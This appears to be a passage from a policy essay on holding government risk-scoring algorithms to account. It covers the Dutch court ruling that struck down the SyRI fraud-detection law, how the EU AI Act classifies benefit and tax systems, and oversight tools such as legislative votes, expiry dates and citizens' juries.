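On 5 February 2020, The Hague District Court used a power that auditors lack and struck down the law behind a government risk system. Its judgment, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), concerned Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI), which the government used to look for benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law.

Municipalities, the tax office and benefit agencies could ask the minister of social affairs to combine their records. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including people's work, tax, property, housing and past fines. Software gave points for each warning sign, such as a bank balance that had grown very quickly. Analysts reviewed cases that scored above a threshold and removed hits they thought were false. The minister could then send the agencies a "risk report", which marked the person as worth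 investigating.

The minister could keep a risk report for up to two years. The law did not require anyone to tell the person about it, although people could ask whether there was a report on them. The government had launched five SyRI projects since 2015 and used the system only in what officials called problem districts.

Several civil society groups sued in March 2018, and a trade union federation joined them. They said SyRI might be using self-learning software. The government answered that SyRI was a simple decision tree that compared existing facts, but refused to reveal the model because people might change their behaviour to avoid it. The court said it could not assess this description without verifiable information. It assumed for its ruling that SyRI was not yet using deep learning, but noted that the law would have allowed it.

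The judges agreed that fraud was serious enough to justify some intrusion into private life, and they did not object to risk profiles as such. But they found that the SyRI law did not strike the fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting people's privacy that the European Convention on Human Rights requires.

Secrecy was the main reason. People could not defend themselves against a risk report if they did not know which facts had raised their score. No one could check either whether the model linked poverty or an immigrant background to fraud. The analysts' review did not solve this, because how they made the final selection was also secret.

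The court also objected that no independent body checked beforehand whether a project needed all the data it combined. Each agency judged only its own contribution, and the committee that advised the minister consisted of organisations with an interest in catching fraud. The government had carried out one privacy assessment for the whole law before the EU's current data protection rules took effect, but it had carried out none for the individual projects.

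The groups that challenged SyRI only had to show that the law allowed a serious intrusion that nobody outside government could verify, not that the system had wrongly accused anyone. An auditor who meets the same secrecy can only report it and recommend a change. American agencies must switch off AI that does not meet their government's standards, but the agencies apply this rule themselves.

The court's order removed the legal basis for SyRI but left in place a separate provision that lets agencies share data to fight fraud. The court refused to make the government reveal the risk models or destroy all the data it had collected. It also said further legal safeguards might make up for some secrecy, so parliament could try again with a better law. The ruling came six years after the SyRI law took effect.

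Judges also depend on what the government tells them. In the SyRI case, the lack of information counted against the state, but a court deciding whether a model was accurate would need evidence. In judicial review, British public bodies have a duty of candour, a duty to give the court a full and honest account of their decisions. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards propose adding algorithm audits to this duty so that judges would have independent findings about a system and its data.

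### Benefits and taxes under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its strictest requirements for a list of high-risk uses. The list includes systems that public authorities use to judge whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim those benefits. The requirements include data quality checks, record-keeping and human oversight. A public body must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before it first uses such a system, and people can ask for an explanation of a decision that seriously affects them.

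The Act treats tax systems more lightly. The list also includes certain law enforcement systems, but recital 59, part of the Act's introductory text, states that systems meant for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities should not count as law enforcement. The list has no separate entry for choosing which returns to examine. The model that selected the electrician would therefore probably not be high-risk in Europe, although IRS policy would class it as high-impact. A system built for criminal investigations of tax fraud could still be high-risk, and data protection law applies in either case.

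The Dutch tax office's childcare benefits model would probably be high-risk under the Act, but the model it uses to check VAT refunds would not. An administrative tax check is often less serious than a police investigation, and officials may have had this in mind. But an examination can delay a refund for months, and a family waiting for it may not care whether the money is a benefit or a tax credit.

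The Act also covers only AI. Software that applies a fixed formula written by people generally falls outside it, so a European version of Australia's income averaging could probably fall outside it too. The Dutch data protection authority cites this as a reason to keep national registers, because simple programs that are not AI are also used to award and reclaim benefits.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. A 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including benefits, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). Nobody can yet judge how well these duties protect claimants.

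### Votes, expiry dates and citizens' panels

A risk model could comply with all of these rules and still serve a goal that voters would reject. Congress could vote on the goal, for example on whether the IRS should look for wrongly claimed credits or for all unpaid tax. Members could do this without reading any code, but they would need estimates like those Elzayn and colleagues produced, showing who would be audited under each option, how much it would raise and what it would cost.

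Such a vote is still only a proposal. Green suggests a broader requirement that the public review and approve an agency's case for an algorithm before the agency can use it.

Elected politicians set numerical goals in other fields. British ministers give the Bank of England an inflation target, currently 2 per cent, and the Bank chooses the interest rate to meet it. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the Bank's governor has to explain why in an open letter. The arrangement relies on statisticians outside the Bank to measure inflation. But a tax office often measures its own success, as English hospitals did under the star ratings, so a vote on its goal would need to come with an independent check on the results.

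Dutch municipal councillors doubt that they know enough about AI, and only a few local audit offices occasionally investigate it, according to the *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024). The report recommends national investment to support them.

If the law behind a system has an expiry date, it lapses unless the legislature renews it. Supporters then need a majority to keep the system, so critics can stop it without winning a majority of their own. The SyRI law had no expiry date. If it had been set to expire after four years, ministers would have had to defend it in parliament at the start of 2018, shortly before the groups went to court.

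A French law passed in 2019 let the tax and customs authorities collect public posts from online platforms to look for fraud, but only as a three-year experiment. Parliament later extended it. An expiry date makes legislators decide whether to renew a system, but they may not decide carefully, and may renew it simply because staff have come to depend on it. They would have more evidence if the law also required an independent audit a few months before the vote.

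Citizens' juries bring together people chosen to reflect the population, who hear from experts and then discuss a question for several days. In 2019 Britain's Information Commissioner helped run two such juries on decisions made with AI, though neither considered tax. The jurors generally put accuracy ahead of explanations in medical cases, but wanted explanations in recruitment and criminal justice.

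A panel could consider whether a tax office should accept lower revenue in order to examine fewer people on low incomes. Its answer would be better informed than the answers to a quick poll. But a panel usually only advises, and the officials who choose its question and its experts can influence the result. If officials had asked a panel only how to make Smart Check fairer, the panel might never have discussed whether the city should build it.
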